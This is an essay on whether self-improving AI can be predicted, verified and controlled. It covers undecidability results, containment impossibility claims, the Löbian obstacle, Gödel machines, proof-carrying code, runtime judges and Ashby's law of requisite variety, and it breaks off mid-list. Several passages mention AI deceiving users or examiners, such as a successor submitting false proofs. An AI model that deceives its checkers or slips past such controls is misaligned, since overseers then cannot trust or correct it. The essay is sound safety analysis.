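For some processes, any later step can be calculated directly from the exact starting value, but an irreducible process has to be worked through step by step even when its start is known perfectly.

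Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested whether irreducible processes are as unpredictable as the term suggests. They used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that repeatedly change colour. In the simplest kind, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 rules of this kind. One, rule 110, can carry out any computation a computer can, which makes it irreducible.

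For each rule, the two physicists grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, discarded some of the detail, and looked for a new rule that would always predict the blocks correctly. They found one for 240 of the 256. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if a block counts as black only when all three of its cells are black, solid black stretches simply shrink from both ends until they vanish, and new ones never form. Even rule 110, which has no general shortcut, allows one prediction of this sort, though not a very interesting one. The pattern white-black-white-black-white can be present at the start but never appears afterwards.

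Israeli and Goldenfeld failed to find coarse descriptions of the other 16 rules, and they didn't know whether they had run out of computing power or met a deeper obstacle. A coarse description of self-improving AI would also have to cover what people care about. It might be easy to predict how much electricity a successor will use but very hard to predict whether it will deceive its users.

### Parts that nobody listed

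The logistic map and the cellular automata each have a fixed list of possible states. In a 1991 book on self-modifying systems, the Hungarian theorist George Kampis argued that living things, minds and languages have no such list, and he called them component systems. A cell that makes a new kind of protein can carry out reactions that were impossible before, and the products of those reactions can make others possible. Kampis thought that nobody could predict which new kinds of parts a component system would create, however much they knew about its past. His *The Internal Origin of Complexity* calls it a common mistake to suppose that everything comes from somewhere.

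*Chaotic Logic* (Goertzel, 1994) describes Kampis's key idea as a limit on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds, roughly, that a computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure. In Kampis's view, the thesis applies only to simple systems, and no program can model complex ones. Goertzel was sympathetic but critical, and he proposed a different model of self-generating systems.

Kampis argued that listing a system's possible components in advance would be useless. Describing a component takes about as much information as building it, and the number of components explodes, so the quickest way to learn what they do is to let the system run. Proteins, for example, are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid, so a list of all possible chains of length 100 would have $20^{100}$ entries, or about $10^{130}$. A "new" protein would then be just an entry that no cell has used yet, but a list of components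 does not show what they can do in combination.

This is a good reply, but it weakens the original claim. If the trouble is that the list of states is too long and there are no shortcuts, then component systems are subject to combinatorial growth and irreducibility, but it is less clear that they are impossible to compute. For software, the list is certainly closed, since a memory of $N$ bits has exactly $2^N$ states.

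Examiners of an AI system cannot list in advance everything they may need to check. If a company requires its reviewing program to approve every change, and the system then reorganises itself so that no separate reviewer exists, the requirement no longer applies to anything. A cap on computing power or a ban on outgoing network connections would still apply, because these limits cover any program, including kinds that nobody has imagined. People who write rules for self-improving systems should probably prefer such limits where they can.

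### The claim that intelligent machines are impossible

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, draw a much stronger conclusion from complexity. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that nobody will ever build an AI that matches human intelligence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The only way to build such an AI is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
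2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.
5. So an AI with human-level intelligence is impossible.

They then rule out runaway self-improvement. They argue that a machine trying to build a better machine would at first need people's help, and that only an AI with human-level intelligence could persuade people to provide it. By "impossible" they mean mathematically impossible, not just beyond today's technology, and they apply the word even to machines as intelligent as crows.

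The argument depends mostly on its third step. Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, defend this step with three properties of complex systems. The variables that describe a complex system can change, much as Kampis said. The system behaves differently in different contexts. It is also non-ergodic, by which they mean that its past behaviour is never a representative sample. They conclude that nobody can collect adequate training data for real conversation, or for driving through the centre of San Francisco, where a flock of birds may cross the road just as a child runs after a ball.

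Landgrebe and Smith's definition of ergodic is unusually strict, requiring a system to spend equal time in regions of equal size. The logistic map fails this test because it spends over three times as long in the lowest tenth of its range as in the middle tenth. Mathematicians still class it as ergodic, and they know its long-run statistics exactly. So a system's past can be a good guide to its future even if the system fails their test. Their argument is stronger for systems whose statistics change, such as financial markets.

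Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that current mathematics can't model complex systems accurately enough. They compare their result to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, which provably no single procedure can answer for every program. But that proof derives a contradiction, and theirs does not. Rapaport also doubts that intelligence requires such accurate models, since people get by with rough ones. Landgrebe and Smith have replied that they never demanded perfection. In their view, mathematics can't adequately model even a parrot that solves an unfamiliar problem at the first attempt.

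The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) disputes the first two steps. He points out that copying a particular system is different from building another of the same type. Meteorologists can't say exactly where a given hurricane will come ashore, but they can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Likewise, an engineer might build something with human-level intelligence without copying anybody's brain. Simon adds that training a neural network may itself have many of the features that Landgrebe and Smith regard as marks of complexity, including chaos.

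By 2026 events had tested several of their claims. Waymo's driverless taxis have carried the public through San Francisco since 2024, although they use detailed maps and can ask remote staff for advice. Language models hold long conversations on almost any subject. In *LLMs and practical knowledge*, Smith (2024) listed work in which he believed AI would never have any success, including every task that involves creativity, and he predicted that AI models would fail at science. Anthropic agents have since done such work, designing every experiment in a safety project.

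Landgrebe and Smith haven't changed their minds, and their publisher describes the core argument as unchanged in the second edition (2025). *Barry Smith on Artificial Intelligence* (Kinsella, 2025) transcribes an interview in which the host asked whether they were 100% certain. Smith answered that this didn't matter, because "you only ever achieve greatness through bravery". He then made a new prediction that no machine will beat people at poker when the players can see one another. They can also say that a chatbot only computes likely text without understanding it. That may be true, but the third step was about what machines can do, and a machine that does research without understanding it could still build its successor.

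Weather is a more direct test, because Landgrebe and Smith count it among their complex systems. Sceptics once estimated that forecasting it from data alone would take about $10^{30}$ years of records. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models trained on about 40 years of records now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures. The AI models do well partly because they ignore detail. In a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, made good forecasts. Networks given all the data made errors about seven times as large, because small errors in the fast variables quickly spread to the slow ones. Pangu-Weather, a leading AI weather model, showed a similar pattern. Its forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days when it advanced 24 hours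 at a time, but for only 2 days when it advanced one hour at a time.

So a complex system can be predicted well enough for engineering from a modest amount of data, at the right level of detail. But the same AI weather models do badly on extremes with no precedent in their training data, much as Landgrebe and Smith would expect. This weakness matters more for self-improving AI than for weather, because next week's weather will mostly resemble some earlier week's, while companies build successor systems to do things that earlier versions couldn't.

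The second step of the argument has turned out to be the weakest. Landgrebe and Smith assume that engineers must be able to predict a system before they can build it. But AI companies build their models first and learn what they do afterwards. Even though the companies know every parameter of a model, they have to run it to find out what it will write. This is a worse situation for safety than the one Landgrebe and Smith describe, in which nobody would ever have to control a machine more intelligent than people.

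Examiners can estimate how often a successor will fail on tasks like the ones they have tested, just as an insurer can estimate next year's claims without knowing who will crash. They have much less evidence to work from when the successor meets a situation unlike any in the tests, or changes how it trains the version after it. A failure rate of one in a thousand may be acceptable for an AI that books flights, but it is not very reassuring if a single failure could be irreversible.

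## What can and cannot be proved about a system that changes itself

A proof that a program never sends a password over the network covers every situation, including those that examiners didn't think to test. But several theorems limit what anyone can prove about programs. The main ones are correct, but they don't show that nobody can control advanced AI, as some writers conclude.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

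Some programs stop and others run forever, and it isn't always obvious which. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false, so predicting whether it halts means settling the conjecture. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that takes any program and any input and always determines, in a finite time, whether the program will stop.

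Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If there were such a procedure, called HALTS, a programmer could use it to write a program called CONTRARY. CONTRARY would take the text of any program and use HALTS to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the answer was yes, CONTRARY would run forever, and if the answer was no, it would stop. When given its own text, CONTRARY would therefore do the opposite of what HALTS predicted. HALTS would be wrong either way, so it can't exist.

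The halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers it correctly in every case. Individual cases can still be easy. For example, a program that only prints "hello" will clearly stop.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as ever printing the letter X. No procedure can work out for every program whether it has such a property. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it is under 100 lines long or contains the word "delete", which a checker can easily find out.

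### A perfect checker for forbidden acts

Suppose a company wants a checker that reads the code of any AI agent and determines whether the agent will ever commit some forbidden act, such as wiping a hospital's records. Take any program P, run it where it can't affect the outside world, and build this agent around it:

```
def agent():
    run_in_isolation(P)
    wipe_records()
```

The agent reaches its second instruction only if P halts, so it wipes the records if P halts and never does otherwise. A perfect checker could be used to find out whether P halts, and since P can be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing showed that no algorithm can solve it, so a perfect checker can't exist. Running a copy of the agent somewhere safe doesn't help either, because if P is still running after a year, the examiners don't know whether it will halt the next week.

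In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this argument to machines far more intelligent than people. They assume that such a machine can run any program a computer can run, that its input is as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one of its possible operations harms people. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. They conclude that no algorithm can sort every combination of program and input into harmful and harmless, so no algorithm can contain the machine in this sense.

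A lot depends on the requirement that containment let the machine act when its actions are harmless. Switching the machine off would prevent harm, but it doesn't count as containment here because it also blocks harmless actions. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checkers are possible, with an error rate that can be as small as one likes but never zero. But approving a harmful program is worse than rejecting a harmless one. A checker could approve only the programs it can prove are safe. It would reject some harmless programs, perhaps a great many, but it would never approve a harmful one, as long as its definition of "harmful" was right. Programmers already accept a similar limit in many languages, whose compilers reject any program whose data types they can't verify, including some that would have run perfectly well.

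The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers care about particular ones. Pythagoras' theorem, for example, has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues had tried to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program as part of its work. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

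That is harder to imagine now than it was in 2021, because coding agents routinely write and run new programs, and much of their usefulness comes from this. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues that any AI system expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in undecidable ways. But if the software around an agent stops every program after ten minutes, every program halts, and the argument from the halting problem no longer works. Determining whether a program will do harm in those ten minutes then involves a finite number of cases, although there may be far too many to check.

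### Predicting a smarter agent

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a much shorter impossibility proof. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can precisely and consistently predict which specific actions it will take, even if they know its final goals.

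The proof assumes that anyone who can predict a system's decision is smart enough to have made it. But a person with the system's code and inputs could work through the computation by hand over a few million years and get every decision right. The assumption therefore holds only if being as smart as the system includes being as fast. With that condition the conclusion is plausible, since a prediction that comes millions of years late is useless. The conclusion is also modest, because Yampolskiy accepts that people can still make statistical predictions and often foresee the outcome. For example, the developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew it would try to win.

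Programmers can also prove that a chess computer whose moves they can't predict will never move a bishop like a knight, because the code that lists its options produces only legal moves. Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI" impossible. That follows only if engineers can't build in safety the way they build in the rules of chess. They may well be unable to, but the machine's being smarter than its makers doesn't imply that they are.

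Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues more broadly that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He concentrates on what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that recursively improves itself, and he requires complete safety because he thinks partial safety is meaningless when humanity's existence is at stake. He also quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that one way to prove control impossible would be to show that an AI can't modify itself many times while keeping its aims knowably stable and the total probability of failure low.

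The theorems in this section rule out a method that is always right about every program, but they don't establish how likely a particular system is to fail. The probability of disaster could be one in ten or one in a trillion, and the theorems would still hold. Alfonseca and colleagues remark that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubt that this confidence carries over to superintelligence, and they may be right.

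### Safety that has to survive a rewrite

The theorems so far treat a program as fixed. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, also asks whether people can know that a safe system will still be safe after it modifies itself.

The static half of the paper combines Rice's theorem with two others. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent theory can prove every true statement if it is strong enough for arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms, so some safe systems may have no proof that they are safe. Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no procedure can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure, which rules out a general method for certifying safety on all possible finite computers at once. The paper concludes that no verification method can combine being infallible, settling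 every case and being fast. For one fixed, finite system, an examiner can in principle check every case, though the search may take impossibly long.

In the dynamic half, $\varphi_x$ is what program $x$ computes, $P$ is the set of safe behaviours, and $\Phi$ turns each program into its successor. The programs that keep their safety status, whether safe or unsafe, are

$$\text{PRESERVE} = \{x : \varphi_x \in P \iff \varphi_{\Phi(x)} \in P\}.$$

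Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide which programs keep their safety status when modified. He assumes that a successor's behaviour depends only on what the current program does, not on how its code is written. He also assumes that at least one safe program has an unsafe successor, and that a program that never gives any answer is unsafe and has an unsafe successor. Under these assumptions, keeping the same safety status is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem applies.

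He then draws the stronger conclusion that, even if examiners know the current version is safe, no algorithm can work out whether the next one will be, unless the system has stopped changing what it computes. This doesn't follow, as an example in the paper shows. In it, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the modification always produces a program that answers only the input 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so examiners who know the current version is safe also know that the next one won't be. The set is undecidable only because examiners may not know whether the current version is safe.

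Some methods of revision do make the question undecidable. For example, a harmless program could store P and write a successor that runs P and then wipes the records. But a company can choose how its system revises itself. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply to a system that can make only a small, fixed set of changes, though this restriction limits the system's ability to improve. So a system can continue to change while provably preserving some property.

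He also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first. To understand a general AI, the supervisor would have to be a general AI too, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on forever. This argument assumes that each supervisor also modifies itself. A program that only checks proofs doesn't need to understand the system that wrote them, and it can stay the same for years.

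Tests of behaviour alone are more vulnerable. Examiners can try only a finite number of inputs at each stage. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of versions that behave well on exactly those inputs and badly on all the others, so every version passes but is unsafe. He uses his knowledge of the tests to build this series, and he doesn't suggest that one is likely to arise by accident. The result also doesn't cover examiners who can read the code or check a proof about it.

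### Trusting a successor's reasoning

An AI that relies on proofs has a further problem when it builds a successor. Suppose it takes an action only when it can prove the action safe in a fixed theory $T$ (a set of axioms and rules of inference). Before it builds a more capable successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory, it needs a general argument, because it can't predict each of the successor's actions. It has to show that the successor will do only what $T$ proves safe, and that whatever $T$ proves is true.

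The AI can't prove the second half of that argument within $T$. Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, from 1955, goes further. For any statement $S$,

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \bigl(\mathrm{Prov}_T(S) \rightarrow S\bigr), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } S,$$

where $\mathrm{Prov}_T(S)$ means "$T$ proves $S$". Let $S$ be the statement 0 = 1. If $T$ could prove that all its own proofs are reliable, it could prove this for 0 = 1 in particular. By Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1, and the theory would be inconsistent.

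Now let $S$ be "deleting file 7 is safe". Unless $T$ already proves $S$, the AI cannot show within $T$ that its successor's proof of $S$ would be trustworthy. In practice, the AI would have to check each of the successor's decisions in advance, which would leave little point in building a more capable successor.

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. They studied "tiling agents", which build successors of the same form as themselves that then do the same, like identical tiles across a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that such an agent trusts later ones because it can prove that whatever they conclude will be true. One way round the obstacle is to give each generation a slightly weaker theory. The first agent's theory includes an axiom that the second agent's theory is reliable, the second's includes one about the third's, and so on. An agent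 that starts with 100 of these axioms can have a line of at most 100 successors.

In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider illustrates the obstacle with an AI called Deep Thought 1.0 that has to design Deep Thought 2.0, and concludes that no containment mechanism can be foolproof. But Löb's theorem limits only what a theory can prove about itself, and people outside the system can use a stronger theory. For example, mathematicians can use set theory to prove that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. This requires trusting set theory, but most of modern mathematics already relies on it. The obstacle also matters only when the successor's safety depends on its reasoning. People don't need to trust the successor's reasoning to show that it can't send an email if its computer has no network connection.

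Some critics ask why a self-modifying AI needs proofs when people make important changes using ordinary judgment. The usual reply is that the AI may make a very large number of changes. To keep the total risk from a billion changes to no more than about 1%, the average risk per change has to be about one in 100 billion, and ordinary judgment isn't that reliable. This reply is good for a system that rewrites itself constantly but weaker for a company that releases a few models a year, although the company's own agents may make many smaller changes between releases.

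Another suggestion is to keep one outer layer fixed and let the AI improve everything inside it, so the fixed layer never has to approve its own replacement. Researchers have also tried to replace certainty with probability. They use reasoners that estimate how likely a mathematical statement is to be true and learn to trust their own later estimates.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a system, described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), that rewrites itself only when it has a proof that the change is worthwhile. It starts with one program that interacts with its surroundings and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, the available information about its surroundings, and a formula for utility, such as expected future reward. The proof searcher looks for new code and a proof that switching to it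 now would bring more utility than keeping the current software. When it finds both, the system switches. The new code can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proves that the machine won't take the first small improvement it finds and miss a bigger one. If the machine leaves its software alone, it keeps searching, so a proof that switching now is better must account for the value of anything it might find later. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and it doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find an improvement.

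Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore good changes if it can't prove that they are good. He doesn't think this should worry anyone, because people can't do much without a proof either. But people constantly adopt improvements without proof, as AI companies do with every new model.

Some changes should be fairly easy to prove useful. If a rewrite makes one part of the program twice as fast and changes nothing else, the machine only has to show that faster is better, without calculating how much reward it will eventually get. The Löbian obstacle is more likely to block a change when the machine tries to replace its whole way of reasoning, because it may then have to show that it can trust the new system's proofs.

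A Gödel machine is not necessarily safe, because it proves only that a change increases utility according to its formula. Schmidhuber gives the example of a task in which the greatest reward comes from repeating one action forever. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, because that software only slows it down. It can change its utility formula only if the new one is better by the standard of the old one, which protects bad formulas from drift as well as good ones.

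Newer systems named after the Gödel machine do without the proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a 2026 conference paper by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, describes coding agents that edit their own code. The researchers judge an agent largely by how well its descendants perform. They found that an agent's own score on coding tests can be a misleading guide to how much its line will improve. The result is useful, but the method relies on evidence from past versions, which a Gödel machine was supposed to make unnecessary.

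### Systems built to be checked

If no checker can handle every program, engineers can build only programs that a checker can handle. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting with components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property.

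An ordinary neural network is a promising component because it carries out a fixed number of calculations and then stops. If its input is $L$ bits long, an examiner could in principle try all $2^L$ inputs. This is impractical because a prompt of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, has $2^{8000}$ possible versions, a number with more than 2,400 digits. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest adding a second program, the judge, which checks each output as it appears and replaces it with a harmless default if it breaks the rules. The combined system's output then always passes the judge's check, however often the company retrains the network. This property is an invariant as long as no revision can alter or bypass the judge.

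*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, warns that the guarantee may fail when a model works in a loop, as it does in an agent. The loop might never end, and the judge has approved only single outputs, so an agent could empty a bank account through a hundred payments, each small enough for the judge to allow. To prevent endless loops, the paper proposes forcing the agent to stop after a certain number of steps. The payments need a different remedy, such as a judge that keeps a running total.

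Strictly speaking, the halting problem doesn't apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A computer with $N$ bits of memory, no outside input and no randomness must either stop or repeat one of its $2^N$ states within $2^N$ steps, and if it repeats a state, it will loop forever. But even one megabit of memory, far less than any phone has, allows $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ states. Melo and colleagues therefore want designers to limit systems to a manageable number of steps, such as $2^{80}$. Even $2^{80}$ steps would take a single processor about 38 million years at a billion steps a second.

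Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking finite machines one at a time never produces a guarantee for all of them. That is correct, but a company needs a guarantee only for the machines it builds. The more serious problem is the work required. There are too many cases to check one by one, so someone has to write proofs that cover a vast number of them at once.

### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, such proofs took specialists a long time to write. CSER mentions a formally verified operating system, but few developers had the resources for this kind of work. By 2026 AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs of major theorems in days or weeks. In a machine-checked proof, a computer program has verified every step. This checking is routine even when the proof is extremely hard to find.

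This makes an older idea called proof-carrying code more practical. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program obeys a stated rule, and the recipient verifies the proof with a small checker before using the program, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier. If a successor AI submitted a false proof to deceive its examiners, the checker would reject it unless the AI had found a bug in the checker. People can guard against that by keeping the checker small enough to inspect and running a second one written independently.

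Gumbau Mezquita objects that proof-carrying code blocks safe actions whose proofs are too long. Cheaper proofs reduce this problem, though some safe programs will never have one. Companies could also afford a new proof for every version, at least for ordinary software. That would shorten the review queue, since a computer can often check in minutes what would take examiners months.

The programs around the model are the easiest parts of an AI system to prove things about. An AI could help prove that an agent can't reach the network except through one gateway, spend more than its budget or edit its own log, and that no update can replace the checker. These are rules about conventional software, and engineers can state them exactly. The model itself is much harder, partly because of its size and partly because nobody knows how to write "never deceives a user" as a mathematical statement about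 billions of parameters.

A proof can show that an agent follows a rule, but not that the rule is the one people wanted. Even a simple rule can miss what they wanted. Suppose an agent must never delete a customer's file. It could still overwrite the file with blanks without breaking that rule. If the rule forbids all changes to files, the agent can't do its job. If the rule allows changes with the customer's consent, the agent can ask a confusing question and treat the reply as consent. Melo and colleagues regard defining the judge as the main practical difficulty of their approach.

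Yampolskiy shows that even a clear instruction can mean many things with the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" The car could brake at once in the middle of the motorway, pull over when it is safe, or drive to the next rest stop because the passenger probably needs a toilet. It could even have stopped at a gym before the passenger said anything, because it had worked out that exercise would do them good. Engineers would have to decide which of these they want before anyone could prove that the car does it.

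A proof also depends on its assumptions about the world. "This agent can't reach the internet" may be a theorem about the software and still be false in practice because someone has plugged in the wrong cable. And if AI writes the rule as well as the proof, people have to read the rule closely, since the checker will accept a correct proof even if the rule is wrong. This is a good reason to prefer short rules. Most people could read and understand a spending limit, but a 10,000-page definition of good behaviour would leave them depending on an AI to explain it.

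## Controlling a system without predicting it

A thermostat can keep a room at 20°C without a weather forecast. It repeatedly measures the temperature, switching the heating on if the room is too cold and off if it is too warm. Engineers call this feedback control, and it is the main reason people may be able to control a system they can't predict.

### Sense, compare, correct

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides the control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and identifies versions of it in management and military planning as well as engineering. A thermostat, for example, might turn the heating on below 19.5°C and off above 20.5°C. An open window, a hard frost and twenty guests all change the measured temperature, and turning the heating on or off deals with all of them.

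Feedback control can work without a forecast of what will go wrong, but only if the engineer knows what the corrections do. An engineer installing a thermostat has to know that the heating warms the room, because if the thermostat were wired backwards, every correction would make the error worse. The effect of a correction is easy to know for a radiator and harder to know for a language model, since retraining a model to stop lying might only teach it to lie more convincingly.

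Another limitation is that a thermostat reacts only after the temperature has started to change. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), pointed out that such a regulator can never be perfect. If it held the temperature exactly constant, it would get no information about what to correct. It uses small errors to prevent large ones, so it works only when small errors come first and do little harm.

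An AI agent can delete a company's only copy of a database without warning. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that reviewing actions afterwards is not enough when they can't be undone and the remaining risk is unacceptable. It suggests that the software around an agent hold such actions until a person approves them, while letting the agent continue any work that doesn't depend on them.

### Looking in the right place, in time

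A thermostat next to a radiator will keep that corner at 20°C and leave the rest of the room cold, because it measures only the temperature in the corner. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) finds a similar problem when people balance a stick on a fingertip. Looking at a low point on the stick makes balancing less robust, and this matters more than using a shorter stick. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies the same idea to the law. A legal condition can be controlled only if someone can measure it and the measurement leads to a decision and an intervention. A log might list every file an agent opened, for example, without showing whether the customer had agreed to that access.

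The correction also has to arrive in time. If a stick's lean $\theta$ grows in proportion to its size, then after a delay $\Delta$ it will be

$$\theta(t+\Delta) = \theta(t)\,e^{\Delta/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the time the lean takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. *To react or not to react?* (2014), a study of people balancing a virtual stick, uses a model of this kind. As long as $\Delta/\tau$ is small, a slow reaction only makes the stick swing more widely. A short stick falls faster, so $\tau$ is smaller and the same reaction time does more damage.

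If a fault in an AI system doubled every month and took three months to correct, it would be eight times as large by the time it was corrected. A company could cope by detecting the fault earlier, correcting it faster or slowing its growth. In the earlier example of versions that arrive faster and faster, more versions would arrive during each review if the review time stayed fixed.

Late corrections can cause errors too. Someone in an unfamiliar shower turns the tap towards hot, feels no change for ten seconds, turns it further and gets scalded. The usual remedy is to make smaller corrections and wait to see what each one does, which is difficult when the error is growing quickly.

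Self-improving AI could go wrong faster and faster, as a stick falls faster the further it leans, or its flaws could level off, as an unheated room stops cooling once it is as cold as the air outside. People have to act quickly if a slightly flawed version tends to build a more flawed successor, but they have much more time if flaws tend to shrink or stay the same size.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

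A controller also needs enough different responses. Ashby used the word *variety* for the number of different states something can be in, and in the 1950s he proved that having little variety limits what a controller can achieve.

Suppose a cold spell can cool a room by any whole number of degrees from 0 to 7, and the heater can add 0, 2, 4 or 6 degrees. With the best setting each time, the room ends up either at its target or one degree below it, so the four responses reduce eight possible disturbances to two outcomes.

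No other set of four responses could leave only one. At any given setting, each cold spell produces a different temperature, so each setting can bring only one of the eight to the target. Four settings can therefore bring at most four cold spells to the same temperature, and the other four have to end up somewhere else. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. If $V$ measures variety in bits, so that eight possibilities count as 3 bits and four as 2, the law becomes

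$$V(\text{outcomes}) \ge V(\text{disturbances}) - V(\text{responses}),$$

and the heater leaves at least 3 − 2 = 1 bit, or two outcomes.

The law doesn't show whether those outcomes are good. A heater that added 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees could also keep the number of outcomes down to two, but one outcome would be four degrees too cold. The law also doesn't show that two outcomes are too many, because most people wouldn't notice a one-degree difference.

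It also assumes that the controller can identify each disturbance before responding, and that under any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* relaxes the second assumption by subtracting a further term, $K$, for whatever the system absorbs without help. If thick walls reduced the eight cold spells to four, with drops of 0, 2, 4 or 6 degrees, the heater could always keep the room exactly at its target. The page also points out that a controller doesn't always need at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, although people often quote the law as saying so. For example, a bacterium can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

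Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law a limited tautology and warns that designers who treat it as a general truth may overlook good options. Ashby accepted that the law was not based on experiment. It is a theorem about tables of disturbances and responses, and it applies to a real system only if the system's table has the right form.

An off switch changes the form of the table because stopping an agent leads to much the same outcome whatever the agent was about to do. One response can therefore deal with millions of possible behaviours. But stopping has to be harmless, and the agent does no work while it is off, so the law matters most to people who want to correct an agent and keep it running.

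*The CASE Framework* (2026) overlooks this when it applies the law to companies that use AI agents. It argues that the variety of the agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with their number, tools and freedom, while a person's variety is fixed, so unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". That would follow if every behaviour needed its own response, but a bank can refuse a million different payments in the same way. Overseers do lack enough variety when they have to understand each mistake and correct it differently, as a senior engineer does when reviewing code.

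### How an overseer can gain variety

One remedy is to limit what the system can do. An agent that takes five steps and can use any of 20 tools at each has 3.2 million possible sequences. Limiting it to five tools reduces that to 3,125. Chin and colleagues point out that rules that control part of a system usually also make that part less able to deal with surprises. For example, a delivery driver who has to follow a fixed route can't go round a closed road.

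The other remedy is to use machines. Ashby imagined someone who has to correct the temperature of a water bath 100 times a day, or 36,500 yes-or-no choices a year. If building a thermostat takes only 1,000 such choices, it replaces about 36 times that many in a year. Ashby compared this with a crane, whose driver can lift a locomotive because the crane's engine supplies the strength.

People who use AI to monitor AI borrow judgement in the same way. *The CASE Framework* writes the requirement as

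$$V_{\text{human}} \times G \ge V_{\text{agents}},$$

where $G$ is the gain from such tools, and it wants companies to treat any shortfall like a load that a structure can't bear. But an engineer can weigh the load, and nobody has a comparable way to measure the variety of a real group of agents. The borrowed judgement may also be bad. Anyone can test a thermostat with a thermometer in an afternoon, but a monitor may have the same blind spots as the model it watches, or the system it watches may have helped to build it.

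Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a controller can do from what it will do. A powerful heater is no use in a blizzard if someone has set it never to run at full power. Likewise, a safety committee may have the right to cancel any project but be too afraid of the chief executive to do so. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what overseers need before they can intervene, including authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation. The intervention must also be available and feasible at that moment. Without these conditions, the overseer may do little except take the blame, becoming what a legal scholar cited in *AI Agents Under EU Law* calls a "liability sponge".

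Oversight also has to be continuous. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* argues that an audit happens only once, while a group of agents keeps producing new behaviour. The paper presents this as a qualitative application of Ashby's law, not a proof. That is appropriate, because an annual audit might be enough for an agent that can do very little harm in a year.

### The argument that no control loop is enough

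Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety researcher, think feedback control must eventually fail for sufficiently advanced AI, even if its goals are good. Their argument is about machinery that has become independent of people, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. The machinery sustains itself. It learns, and it makes and replaces its own parts without human help, all the way from the mines to the chip factories.
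2. Its parts keep changing, because hardware wears out, replacements aren't perfect copies and learning produces new code.
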